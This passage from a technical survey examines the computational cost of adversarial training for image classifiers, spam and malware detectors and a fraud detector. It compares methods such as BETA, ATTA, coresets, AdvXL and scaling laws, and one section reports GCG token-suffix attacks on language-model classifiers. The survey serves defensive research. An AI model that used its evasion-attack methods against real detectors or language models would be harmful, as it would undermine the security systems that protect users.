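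The paper's attacker therefore maximises the margin of a wrong class over the correct one, while the defender keeps the usual loss. If the largest possible margin is positive, the attack succeeds, and if it is negative, no permitted attack can. The attack, called BETA, maximises the margin for each wrong class separately and keeps the result with the largest margin.

With C classes and K steps, training on BETA attacks takes about (C − 1)K + 1 gradient computations per example. For CIFAR-10 with K = 10, this is 91, compared with 11 for PGD. For a detector with two classes, BETA takes no longer than PGD, but the two objectives also lead to the same attacks. The argument for BETA matters more for systems that sort malware into families or email into several categories.

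On CIFAR-10, the best saved network from ten-step BETA training scored 44.32% against APGD, a stronger version of PGD, and the best from ten-step PGD training scored 44.36%. The difference appeared at the end of training, when the BETA network still scored 44.12% and the PGD network had fallen to 42.62%. A defender who saves the best network during PGD training can get about the same robustness as BETA training with far less computation.

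BETA is more useful for testing finished classifiers. On nine robust networks, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast.

BETA training also leaves out the implicit gradient, because it holds the attack fixed when it updates the network. Danskin's theorem does not justify this when the two losses differ. The paper does not measure how much the omission matters.

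### Running the attack again to measure the reaction

LeGo-BiO, the method in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, estimates the attacker's reaction without the attacker's loss, which FAST-BAT and BETA both require. It changes one parameter slightly, runs the attack again and divides the change in the attack by the change in the parameter. In the one-feature example, raising w from 1 to 1.1 moves the attack from −2 to −2.2, so the estimated reaction is −0.2/0.1 = −2, which is correct.

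LeGo-BiO combines this estimate with the gradients of the defender's loss, which it can calculate exactly. It must repeat the test for every parameter, because changing them all at once would mix their effects. Each update therefore needs one attack per parameter, plus one for the starting point.

The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 10/255, using PreActResNet-18 and a 50-step PGD attack with ten random starts.

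| Method | Accuracy on unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeGo-BiO | 77.18% | 39.08% |
| FAST-BAT | 76.04% | 39.84% |
| FAST-AT-GA | 71.40% | 36.44% |
| FAST-AT | 73.34% | 32.56% |

LeGo-BiO roughly matched FAST-BAT with less information about the attacker, but the comparison does not show that estimating the attacker's reaction helped. LeGo-BiO trained on PGD attacks, while FAST-AT and FAST-AT-GA trained on weaker one-step attacks. The paper does not include the natural baseline of ordinary training on the same PGD attacks. LeGo-BiO also used a learning rate that rose and fell during training, while the other three methods used constant rates.

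The experiment is also a min-max problem, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. If PGD finds the exact worst attack and that attack is unique, the implicit gradient is zero, and LeGo-BiO uses a lot of computation to estimate it. A problem in which the attacker and defender have different losses would be a better test.

The network has 11,172,170 parameters. At the speed of FAST-AT in Zhang and colleagues' tests, ten attack steps on a batch of 128 images take about 0.3 seconds, so one complete update would take more than five weeks on that hardware. The paper gives no training time for the CIFAR-10 experiment and does not explain how the method handled so many parameters. It recommends the complete method for problems with a moderate number of parameters and leaves versions that test only some parameters to future work.

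Even a small malware detector would take a long time to train this way, because attacks on programs are slow. With 2,568 parameters, and the 5.73 seconds per file that Louthánová and colleagues measured for Gym-malware, one update would take about four hours for each malicious file. File edits are also discrete, so a small change to a parameter will often leave the chosen edits the same and occasionally replace them with completely different ones. The estimated reaction will therefore be either zero or very large. PGD with sign steps has the same problem.

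### Whether the convergence proofs apply

Many proofs for bi-level methods assume that the lower-level problem is strongly convex, meaning that the attacker's loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The attacker then has only one best response, and the second-derivative matrix has an inverse. In a min-max problem, a filter that adds up weighted features violates this assumption because its log loss curves upwards, so the attacker's loss curves downwards. It violated SiPBA's assumption for the same reason.

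A penalty of (c/2)|δ|² for changing the message can correct the curvature if c is greater than |w|²/4, where |w| is the length of the filter's weight vector. But such a large penalty leaves the attacker very weak. The attacker's best response can bring a message's spam probability below 0.5 only if it started below 0.88, so the proof would apply to an attacker who cannot evade the filter with any spam that it classifies confidently. For a neural network, c would have to exceed the sharpest downward curvature of the attacker's loss anywhere within the limits, which is hard to calculate.

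FAST-BAT's simplified problem is strongly convex by design, because it consists of a linear term and a penalty. Its convergence proof also assumes that the defender's loss changes smoothly with w, although a pixel's reaction stops abruptly when the pixel reaches its limit. The proof covers updates that use the whole implicit gradient, but the experiments used about 0.5% of it at 8/255. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* adds that FAST-BAT is not strictly a bi-level method, because its attack depends on a random starting point as well as on w.

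The proof for LeGo-BiO replaces strong convexity with weaker conditions. The best attack must be unique and change smoothly with w, and any attack with a small gradient must be close to it. Neural networks probably violate the uniqueness condition, since Mądry and colleagues found that PGD from different starting points reached images that were far apart but had similar losses. The proof also assumes that the attacker's gradient is zero at the best attack, which is usually false when pixels have reached their limits.

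Even where its conditions hold, the bound for LeGo-BiO includes an error term proportional to the number of parameters times the average squared distance between the attack found and the best one. With 11 million parameters, keeping that product below 1 requires a typical distance of less than about 0.0003, which is under a tenth of one brightness level in a single pixel.

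## Attacking fewer examples, reusing attacks and using substitute attackers

Accounting for the attacker's reaction makes each update take more computation. A defender can instead keep the ordinary update and reduce the computation used for attacks by attacking fewer examples, starting from earlier attacks, or replacing a slow attack with a faster one. All of these leave some attacks out of training, and the usual tests do not always show which ones.

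### Attacking the examples near the boundary

Ye and colleagues, who attack only a quarter of each batch, choose that quarter by margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is close to zero, a small change may be enough to cause an error. Each example gets the weight

1 / (|margin| + a small constant)

and the program draws examples at random in proportion to these weights. For four images with margins of 0.1, 1, 5 and −5, the weights are about 10, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first draw picks the first image about 88% of the time. The rule ignores the sign of the margin, so it rarely attacks images that the network gets badly wrong. For the first two passes, when margins are unreliable, the program chooses at random.

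Computing the margins takes one forward pass, which the method needs anyway because it also trains on the whole unmodified batch. Ye and colleagues also tried gradient matching, which favours examples whose parameter gradients point in the same direction as the batch average. This requires a separate gradient for every example. For a ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, storing these gradients for a batch of 128 images would take about 5.7 GB.

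The table gives their accuracies in per cent. The attack is 40-step PGD, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Images attacked in training | MNIST, unmodified | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.98 | 0.00 | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| Random quarter | 97.37 | 88.98 | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| Quarter chosen by gradient matching | 98.26 | 90.77 | 73.48 | 32.19 |
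| Quarter chosen by margin | 98.11 | 91.25 | 79.32 | 40.25 |
| All | 97.78 | 91.14 | 78.73 | 38.02 |

The margin rule slightly outperformed full PGD training on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it took 22% less time. However, the CIFAR-10 baseline is weak. Teymourian and colleagues measured 50.6% accuracy against ten-step PGD for a similar network trained with PGD at the same limit. The result for the random quarter is also suspicious, because attacking fewer images normally raises accuracy on unmodified images, but here that accuracy fell by seven points. Ye and colleagues say they test with AutoAttack but report results only for PGD, so their figures don't rule out that the networks only became harder for PGD to attack.

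### Confident but fragile examples

A margin measures how far a score must fall before the network makes an error, but not how quickly an attacker can lower it. Suppose the attacker can change an image by up to 8 units. One image has a margin of 5 that falls by 1 per unit, and another has a margin of 2 that falls by 0.1 per unit. The attacker can fool the network on the first image after 5 units, but the second still has a margin of 1.2 after all 8. The margin rule would favour the second image anyway, because its margin starts smaller.

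Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, try to find such fragile images. They compare the network's scores for an image and an altered copy, which may be flipped, shifted or partly erased. They measure instability as the change in the scores divided by the distance between the two images, and attack the most unstable 20–30% of each batch. They report robust accuracy at least as high as that of the other methods they compared, with the shortest training time.

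Their theory gives this measure only limited support. They prove that a classifier can have a large margin at one point and still change very steeply nearby, but not that training tends to produce such classifiers. They also prove that the measure never overstates the classifier's steepness in a neighbourhood that contains the altered copy. But a flipped image usually differs from the original by far more than 8/255 per pixel, so the instability may lie outside the changes the attacker is allowed to make. The measure can also miss an image that is fragile in only one direction, because the program tries a single random alteration.

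A more direct approach is to run a fast attack on every example and reserve the slower adversarial training for those that prove vulnerable. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) reports comparable robustness with this method, and training 2 to 3.5 times as fast. The method can miss examples that withstand the fast attack but not a stronger one.

### Coresets

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, had already reduced the number of attacks by training on a coreset, a weighted subset that stands in for the whole dataset. If gᵢ is the parameter gradient for the attacked version of example i, they look for a subset S and weights γⱼ that minimise the length of

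(sum of gᵢ over all examples) − (sum of γⱼgⱼ over the examples in S)

For example, if three examples have gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), giving the first a weight of 2 and the third a weight of 1 reproduces the total exactly. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so the program builds one greedily. To save more time, it uses only the gradients of the network's last layer and selects whole batches instead of single examples.

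The program has to attack every example to find these gradients. To limit this computation, it chooses a new coreset only once every several passes and trains only on that coreset until the next selection. If the coreset contains half the data, the program renews it every 20 passes, and each attack has ten steps, then training takes about 5.5 gradient computations per example in the dataset per pass. Selection adds about 0.5, for a total of about 6, compared with 11 for training on the full dataset. The total is still proportional to N.

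With half of CIFAR-10 in the coreset, PGD training took 148 minutes instead of 293. Robust accuracy rose from 41.4% to 45.2%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 83.1% to 80.7%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a 30% coreset reduced training time from 389 to 126 minutes and robust accuracy from 53.0% to 50.4%. Using a coreset with one-step attacks on CIFAR-10 reduced training time from 31 to 16 minutes with almost no change in robustness, but accuracy on unmodified images fell by 3.7 points.

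The network doesn't train on examples outside the coreset until the next selection, and by then it may have become vulnerable to attacks on them. Attacking a separate test set shows whether average robustness has fallen, but not whether the drop is concentrated in particular kinds of example.

### Random selection and neglected classes

In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) chose which examples to attack before training and never attacked the rest. They tested the networks with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Attacking half the training images gave nearly the same robust accuracy as attacking all of them. With seven-step attacks, attacking half takes an average of 4.5 gradient computations per example instead of 8.

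Losch and colleagues ranked images by how uncertain an ordinary network was about them. Attacking the most uncertain images worked much better than attacking the least uncertain, but a random subset did about as well as the most uncertain one at every size they tried. This contradicts Ye and colleagues, who found that selecting by margin beat random selection by ten points on CIFAR-10. Losch and colleagues have the stronger evidence, since they used more datasets, repeated the random selections and tested against AutoAttack. Ranking also requires a complete ordinary training run first, while random selection takes almost no computation. A new selection rule should therefore have to beat a well-trained random baseline.

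Choosing by class is riskier. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cat images in CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the other nine classes averaged 37.8%, and when they attacked only the car images it averaged 17.1%. Accuracy also varied widely between classes. The network trained on attacked cats reached 53% on trucks but only 16% on deer, compared with 60% on deer after full adversarial training. A malware detector trained with attacks on only a few families could have the same problem, so its builders should measure the evasion rate separately for each family.

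### Starting from the previous attack

A network's parameters usually change little from one pass over the training data to the next, so an attack on the old network often works on the new one. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this in a method called ATTA, which saves the change it finds for each image and starts the next pass's attack from there instead of from zero. In one test on CIFAR-10, taking one step per pass for ten passes raised the loss as much as a fresh 12-step attack.

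Training programs often shift and flip images at random in every pass, so a change saved in one pass would land on the wrong pixels in the next. ATTA reverses the shift or flip before saving the change. Without this correction, accuracy against 20-step PGD fell from 50.96% to 42.55%. ATTA also discards the saved changes every ten passes on CIFAR-10, because attacks from early in training soon go out of date.

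| Method | Attack steps per pass | Accuracy against 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 1 | 22.30% | 435 |
| PGD training | 10 | 47.07% | 2,027 |
| ATTA | 1 | 50.96% | 134 |
| ATTA | 3 | 52.56% | 267 |
| ATTA | 10 | 54.33% | 690 |

One-step ATTA was 15 times as fast as ten-step PGD training, but reusing attacks does not explain the whole difference. With ten steps, ATTA was 2.9 times as fast as ten-step PGD training. ATTA trained for 40 passes through the data, while the PGD baseline used its designers' recommended settings, so the number of passes probably differed. Cutting ATTA from ten steps to one made it another 5.1 times as fast and reduced robust accuracy by 3.4 points. This comparison between the two versions of ATTA is a better guide to how much training time a defender could save.

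The main drawback for large datasets is storage, which grows with N × q. At one byte per number, the saved changes take about 150 MB for CIFAR-10 but 190 GB for ImageNet at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels. Zheng and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet in 97 hours on a single graphics card, using two steps per pass. Compared with free training, their network had similar accuracy against 100-step PGD (43.5% versus 43.4%) but was almost four percentage points less accurate on unmodified images.

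Starting from a saved attack can also keep the search in one region after a different change to the input has become more damaging. Fresh attacks on the finished network would reveal this weakness. Zheng and colleagues ran several, though AutoAttack did not yet exist. FGSM-PGI, which also starts from saved information, resisted AutoAttack well in the FastAT Benchmark but needed far more memory.

### Stopping an attack when it succeeds

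A program can also stop each attack as soon as the network makes an error. If half the examples are misclassified after two steps and the rest run for all ten, the average falls from ten steps to six. To save time, the program has to remove finished examples from the batch, because otherwise the graphics processor keeps processing them until the last attack ends. The saving shrinks as the network becomes more robust, because more attacks run to the step limit.

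If an attack stops as soon as it causes an error, the examples that the network finds hardest get the weakest attacks, because they need the fewest steps. Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a 0.55 probability of being malicious. One step might lower this to 0.48, which evades detection at a threshold of 0.5 and gives a training loss of 0.73. More steps might have lowered it to 0.05, with a loss of 3.0. Training on the file after one step teaches the detector to resist a small change, but may leave it open to a larger one. Ye and colleagues make this criticism of Adversarial Training with Early Stopping, a method from 2020, and say that it lowers the robustness the network can reach.

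However, weaker attacks on hard examples can also help. Zhao and colleagues improved both kinds of accuracy by halving the limit for the images that the network was least confident about. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) removes hard images from training altogether. It found that, on small subsets of CIFAR-10 made up of half hard and half random images, dropping the hard half midway through training improved robustness.

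Those results may not carry over to malware, because a hard image may be blurred or ambiguous, whereas a malicious file that barely triggers the detector is a good starting point for an attacker. Developers who stop attacks early in training should therefore measure evasion separately for files that score just above the threshold. Each attack in that test can stop at its first success, since any score below the threshold counts equally as an evasion.

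### Training on unrealistic attacks

For security detectors, changing feature values directly instead of editing real files could save the most computation. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on these attacks protects against realistic ones. They also tested a text attack that takes little computation and introduces spelling mistakes.

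The table gives the percentage accuracy against the realistic attack and the average time for each attack. For the botnet data, which describe network traffic from infected computers, accuracy is measured on the malicious traffic.

| Task | Cheap attack, seconds | Realistic attack, seconds | No defence | Trained on cheap attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.15 | 0.7 | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
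| Offensive tweets | 0.15 | 0.7 | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| News topics | 0.15 | 0.7 | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.12 | 0.95 | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Virut | 0.12 | 0.95 | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 0.002 | 45.3 | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

In the text tasks, the attack that needed less compute changed letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. Training on misspellings gave some protection, but much less than training on synonyms. Generating four times as many misspelled examples still gave less protection than training on synonyms.

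In the botnet task, the fast substitute attack was PGD, stopped as soon as it succeeded. None of its examples satisfied the known constraints on network traffic, such as the relation between the number of packets and the number of bytes. Training on them still protected the detector completely against FENCE, a gradient attack that respects those constraints. On the Neris data, which Dyrmishi and colleagues examined in detail, both attacks made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, so the unrealistic PGD examples targeted the same weakness as FENCE.

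The malware result was the opposite. The realistic attack, AIMED, edits Windows files and runs them in isolation to check that they still work. Retraining on 1,500 of its files raised accuracy by 19 points, while 1,500 PGD examples raised it by 0.6, or about six test files. Using 6,000 PGD examples did not help either. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so PGD attacked a separate neural network. This may explain some of the failure. But MoEvA2, which searches without gradients, also failed to help, even though it took 36 seconds per example. It obeys known rules about the features, but that is not enough if the search explores the wrong changes.

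Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences between domains to the direction and size of the changes the attacks make. The average cosine similarity between changes from low-compute attacks and those from realistic attacks was 0.88 to 0.97 for the botnet data and 0.89 to 0.92 for the two text tasks they measured, but only 0.39 for malware. AIMED also moved files about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, relative to the distance to the nearest harmless file.

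This explanation fits malware best. In the text tasks, the directions were about as similar as in the botnet tasks, but the protection was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the misspellings covered a narrower range of changes than the synonyms. On the Neris and Virut data, PGD moved examples only a quarter as far as FENCE and still gave full protection, so changes of similar size do not seem essential.

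Testing against realistic attacks revealed the failure on malware, which testing with PGD alone could have missed. But the botnet and malware detectors were each tested against only one realistic attack, and the best malware detector was trained on that same attack. Only the text experiments used a second realistic attack, and training on synonyms helped against that one too. A score of 100% against FENCE could also mean that training had disrupted FENCE's gradient search. Testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients could check this.

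Defenders can quickly test whether a substitute works for their own detector, since 300 realistic test files take less than four hours at 45.3 seconds each. Dyrmishi and colleagues advise dropping a substitute that brings no improvement on a small scale, because adding more of its examples did not help in their experiments.

### Training a generator to attack

A defender can also train a generator that produces attacks without a new search for each example. This saves time only if the defender needs enough attacks. If training takes 100 hours and each attack then takes one second instead of 45, the defender recovers the training time after about 8,200 attacks. But a generator learns the weaknesses of a particular detector, so the defender may have to train it further after each update to the detector.

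Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan (2026), in *ProFraudGuard*, describe such a system at Amazon. It looks for fraudulent business accounts at registration, when the company knows little more than a business name and an email address. A small language model, combined with numerical features, scores each registration. A larger language model writes fake registrations that try to get a low score. The two train in a loop:

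1. The generator writes a set of fake registrations.
2. The detector makes 4,016 updates on real registrations and these fakes, which carry the label "fraud".
3. The generator trains against the new detector, becoming more likely to write registrations that earned above-average rewards.
4. The loop returns to step 1, for six rounds in total.

The generator's main reward is −ln D, where D is the probability of fraud that the detector gives the fake registration. This equals the detector's usual log loss on a fraud, so the generator and detector play a min-max game on this part of the reward. The generator also gets rewards for a valid format and for differing from past registrations, and a penalty for copying legitimate ones. Without that penalty, it could get low fraud probabilities by writing ordinary registrations, and the detector would learn to flag honest customers.

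Reusing each set of fakes for thousands of updates means far fewer have to be generated, but the detector trains on increasingly outdated attacks as each round goes on. The whole loop runs offline, and only the small detector handles live registrations, so the generator does not delay customers.

### What the ProFraudGuard results measure

The original detector was trained on 200,000 registrations from two years. For comparison, Singh and colleagues updated a copy of it on three months of newer registrations and about 50,000 fakes from a language model that received no feedback from the detector. They trained the ProFraudGuard detector on newer registrations and fakes from the loop, then tested all three detectors on about 18,000 investigator-labelled registrations from a later month.

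| Detector | Share of fraud among the 10% with the highest scores | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Updated with fakes from a fixed generator | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| ProFraudGuard | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The last column summarises how many alarms are correct as the threshold varies, and higher is better. ProFraudGuard improved on the original detector, while fakes from the fixed generator made the original worse. Singh and colleagues found that those fakes often had formatting errors and lacked novelty, so a poor generator can harm the detector.

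The comparison does not include the original detector updated on the newer registrations alone, so some of ProFraudGuard's advantage may come from more recent data instead of the simulated attacks. The system reportedly found 21.51% more fraud than earlier systems. In one week of data, the original detector accounted for 18.46 points of that increase, and the adversarial training added 3.05. The estimated 17.6% increase in annual savings comes from an offline analysis.

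Singh and colleagues also prove that training converges, but the proof assumes that the generator is a best response to the detector at the start of every round, so it cannot show that the generator found the best attacks. The generator may miss attacks very different from those it was originally trained on, or attacks that its rewards discourage, such as frauds that closely imitate honest businesses.

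No outside group checked these results. All three authors work at Amazon, the data are private, and the additional fraud was measured against Amazon's own systems. Testing on a later month kept the test data out of training, and the investigators' labels make the test more realistic than one on generated fakes. But the fraudsters in that month were not responding to the new detector. The paper gives no evasion rate for the finished detector against its own generator or a newly trained one, so its results would not show whether the loop had missed any attacks.

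## What training on large datasets has cost and gained

Researchers have run adversarial training on more than a billion images, using gradient attacks that they kept weak for most of the run. The largest experiments on spam and malware are far smaller. More data makes networks more robust, but each further gain takes much more computation than the last.

### From ImageNet to a billion images

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) extended adversarial training from small problems to ImageNet. The trained networks learned to resist one-step attacks. Some also classified attacked images better than unmodified ones, an effect the paper calls label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to decide how to change each pixel, so the changes carry information about the label, and a network can learn to recognise them. Multi-step training on ImageNet remained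 impractical for most researchers until free training and the one-step methods reduced the computation required.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) increased the scale of training about a thousandfold. Their AdvXL method trains vision transformers, networks that process an image as a series of patches. The table compares a large version (ViT-L) with a huge one (ViT-H). The training data for every run includes ImageNet. Compute is relative to the top row, and the attack is 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

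| Network | Additional data | Images processed, millions | Compute | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 294 | 1 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 294 | 3.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, 13 million images | 294 | 1 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 827 | 2 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 827 | 4.8 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
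| ViT-L | LAION-400M, 400 million images | 2,598 | 5.2 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion images | 5,158 | 23 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Adding ImageNet-21K to the training data raised ViT-L's accuracy under attack by 1.4 points. This took no extra computation, because training processed the same total number of images and repeated each one less often. Computation depends on E·N, the number of passes times the number of images in the dataset, so a defender with a larger dataset can keep it constant by making fewer passes. AdvXL made about four passes over DataComp-1B, compared with 200 in its standard schedule for ImageNet alone.

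Larger networks also needed more data to be worthwhile. On ImageNet alone, ViT-H took 3.4 times as much computation as ViT-L for a gain of 0.2 points, but with ImageNet-21K it gained 2.2 points. The last two rows change several things at once, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from the data.

The largest AdvXL network, with about a billion parameters, kept 71.0% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier network, but took about 12 times as much computation to train. Wang and colleagues estimate that training at this scale takes on the order of thousands of processor-days.

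### How AdvXL reduced the cost

AdvXL uses small images and weak attacks for most of training, then finishes with a short stage of full-size images and three-step attacks. In the standard version, the long stage uses images of 112 × 112 pixels and one attack step, and the final stage uses images of 224 × 224 pixels.

Wang and colleagues tested these choices on a smaller transformer, using ImageNet alone. Shrinking the images cut the computation of the long stage by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding a random three-quarters of each image saved as much computation but lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%. Using one attack step in the long stage instead of three halved the computation, as the K + 1 formula predicts, and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

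The researchers trained the billion-parameter network on images of 84 × 84 pixels, with two attack steps, during the long stage. They estimate that full-resolution training with strong attacks would have taken about 20 times as much computation. Counting gradient computations and pixels gives a similar ratio if full resolution means 336 × 336, the size used at the end of training. If it means 224 × 224, the ratio is closer to nine.

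The earlier ImageNet networks in the comparison also used only two or three attack steps per image, whereas ten is common on CIFAR-10. Using fewer steps was therefore already normal practice on large datasets.

Web images rarely come with reliable labels, so AdvXL uses their captions. A fixed text network converts each caption into a vector, and the image network learns to produce a vector close to the correct caption's. The attacker changes the image to push the two vectors apart.

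In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% accuracy against AutoAttack on ImageNet using generated images. If they used the same 5,000 test images as AdvXL, they classified 27 more correctly. They also found that the training loss could oscillate and cause overfitting, so training still needed monitoring despite the larger dataset.

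A defender can make one large training run serve several applications by reusing the trained network. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which AdvXL networks process the images for models that handle both images and text.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs, although AdvXL improved accuracy on both unmodified and attacked inputs as it grew. To address this loss, *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on unmodified images and another on attacked ones, and periodically combines their parameters. With ten-step attacks, the extra copy raises the number of gradient computations per example only from 11 to 12.

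### Why robust training needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially robust generalization requires more data* (2018) that training a robust classifier can require many more examples than training an ordinary one, whichever training method the defender uses.

Suppose the detector uses 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in malicious files and −1 in legitimate ones, with a standard deviation of 5. The defender sets each weight to the feature's average over the training files, after reversing the signs of the legitimate files. With only one training file, most of each weight is noise, but the detector still classifies more than 99.9% of new files correctly because the errors in the 10,000 weights largely cancel out.

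Training on one file is enough for ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't make the detector robust to an attacker who can change every feature by 0.5. The attacker moves each feature against its weight, so the errors in the weights add up instead of cancelling, and almost every malicious file evades the detector. With 16 training files, the weights are accurate enough for the detector to catch nearly all the attacked files.

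### What more computation would buy

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness improves with more data and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated up to 100 million synthetic ones for these measurements. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on ten-step attacks and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

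loss = 6.69/P^0.24 + 9.89/N^0.23 + 0.48

where P is the number of parameters and N the number of training images. Accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack is then approximately 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

The exponents are small, so improvement is slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Computation is proportional to P × N, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much computation. Increasing computation does not reduce the constant 0.48.

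The next table applies the fitted formula to different compute budgets, measured in FLOPs (arithmetic operations), with each budget split in the best way between parameters and images. One column assumes images from the best generator in the study, and the other assumes perfect images.

| Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy, best generator | Robust accuracy, perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
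| 10²³ | 78% | 83% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

The formula works reasonably well near the top of the table. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to guide the training of a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million synthetic images, counting repeats, mixed with real ones. Training took more than 10²¹ FLOPs, and the network reached 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. The lower rows of the table extrapolate far beyond any experiment. A budget of 10³⁰ FLOPs would take 25,000 H100 graphics processors about 3,000 years.

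The formula also showed that the previous record-holding network was too large for the computation used to train it and had been trained on too few images. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher.

The 90% limit is uncertain. A different formula in the same study has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the limit at about 87%. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether synthetic training images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores. If so, adding synthetic data would help less on new images than these results suggest.

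Part of the limit arises because the attack can change an image so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Using their answers and GPT-4's, Bartoldson and colleagues judged that this had happened to 727 of them. If people could classify all the other test images, their average accuracy would be about 90%. This agrees with the predicted limit, but three people from the same team are a small sample.

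If the builders of a malware detector verify that every edited file is still malicious, the correct label stays the same, so the detector should not have this particular limit. The constants in the formula come from one kind of image, network and attack, so a defender cannot use them to predict evasion rates for malware.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate more precisely how much computation each update takes. A forward pass takes one unit, an ordinary training update takes three, and an attack step takes two because it doesn't need parameter gradients. With ten steps and the TRADES loss, an update takes 27 units, nine times the ordinary amount. Standard ten-step PGD takes 23 units, or 7.7 times the ordinary amount instead of the 11 times given by K + 1. This accounting may also help explain why each attack step in Shafahi and colleagues' timings added less than a full training step.

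### Spam filters built from language models

For text, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied classifiers made from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They used six classification tasks:

- recognising spam emails
- recognising positive film reviews
- choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies
- choosing the less harmful of two replies
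- checking whether two passwords match
- checking whether one word is longer than another

Each classifier was trained on 20,000 examples. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of the text. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for individual tokens, tries them, keeps the best and repeats.

In each retraining round, they attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. Neither number grows with the dataset or the number of rounds, R, so the total computation is proportional to R instead of eventually growing with R². But Li and colleagues' guarantee does not apply, because later rounds leave out most of the pool.

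On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training using only 1,000 attacked examples reduced the attack success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more computation to reach the same robustness. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Among spam classifiers, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

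Protection depended on where the attacker put the extra tokens. Classifiers trained on attacks at the end of a message also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds tokens in the same place. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the message, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders gain from more computation. On the spam task, they calculated how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. When the defender doubled the training computation, the attacker needed less than twice as much as before to keep that rate. Both sides therefore benefit, but for a model of fixed size the attacker gains more.

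Larger models improved the defender's position. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more computation than defending it, but no model in the study had reached that point. The comparison also does not reflect that a defender trains once and can use the filter on millions of emails, while GCG needs a new search for each message.

### The largest datasets so far

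The table shows the largest training sets for the main families of methods, compared with the 2,626,000 training files in EMBER2024.

| Method | Largest dataset | Examples | Size relative to EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining loop with edited malware, Jurečková and colleagues | One malware family and harmless programs | 500, including test files | 0.02% |
| Both levels as a system of equations, Benfield and colleagues | Emails or reviews | 2,000 | 0.08% |
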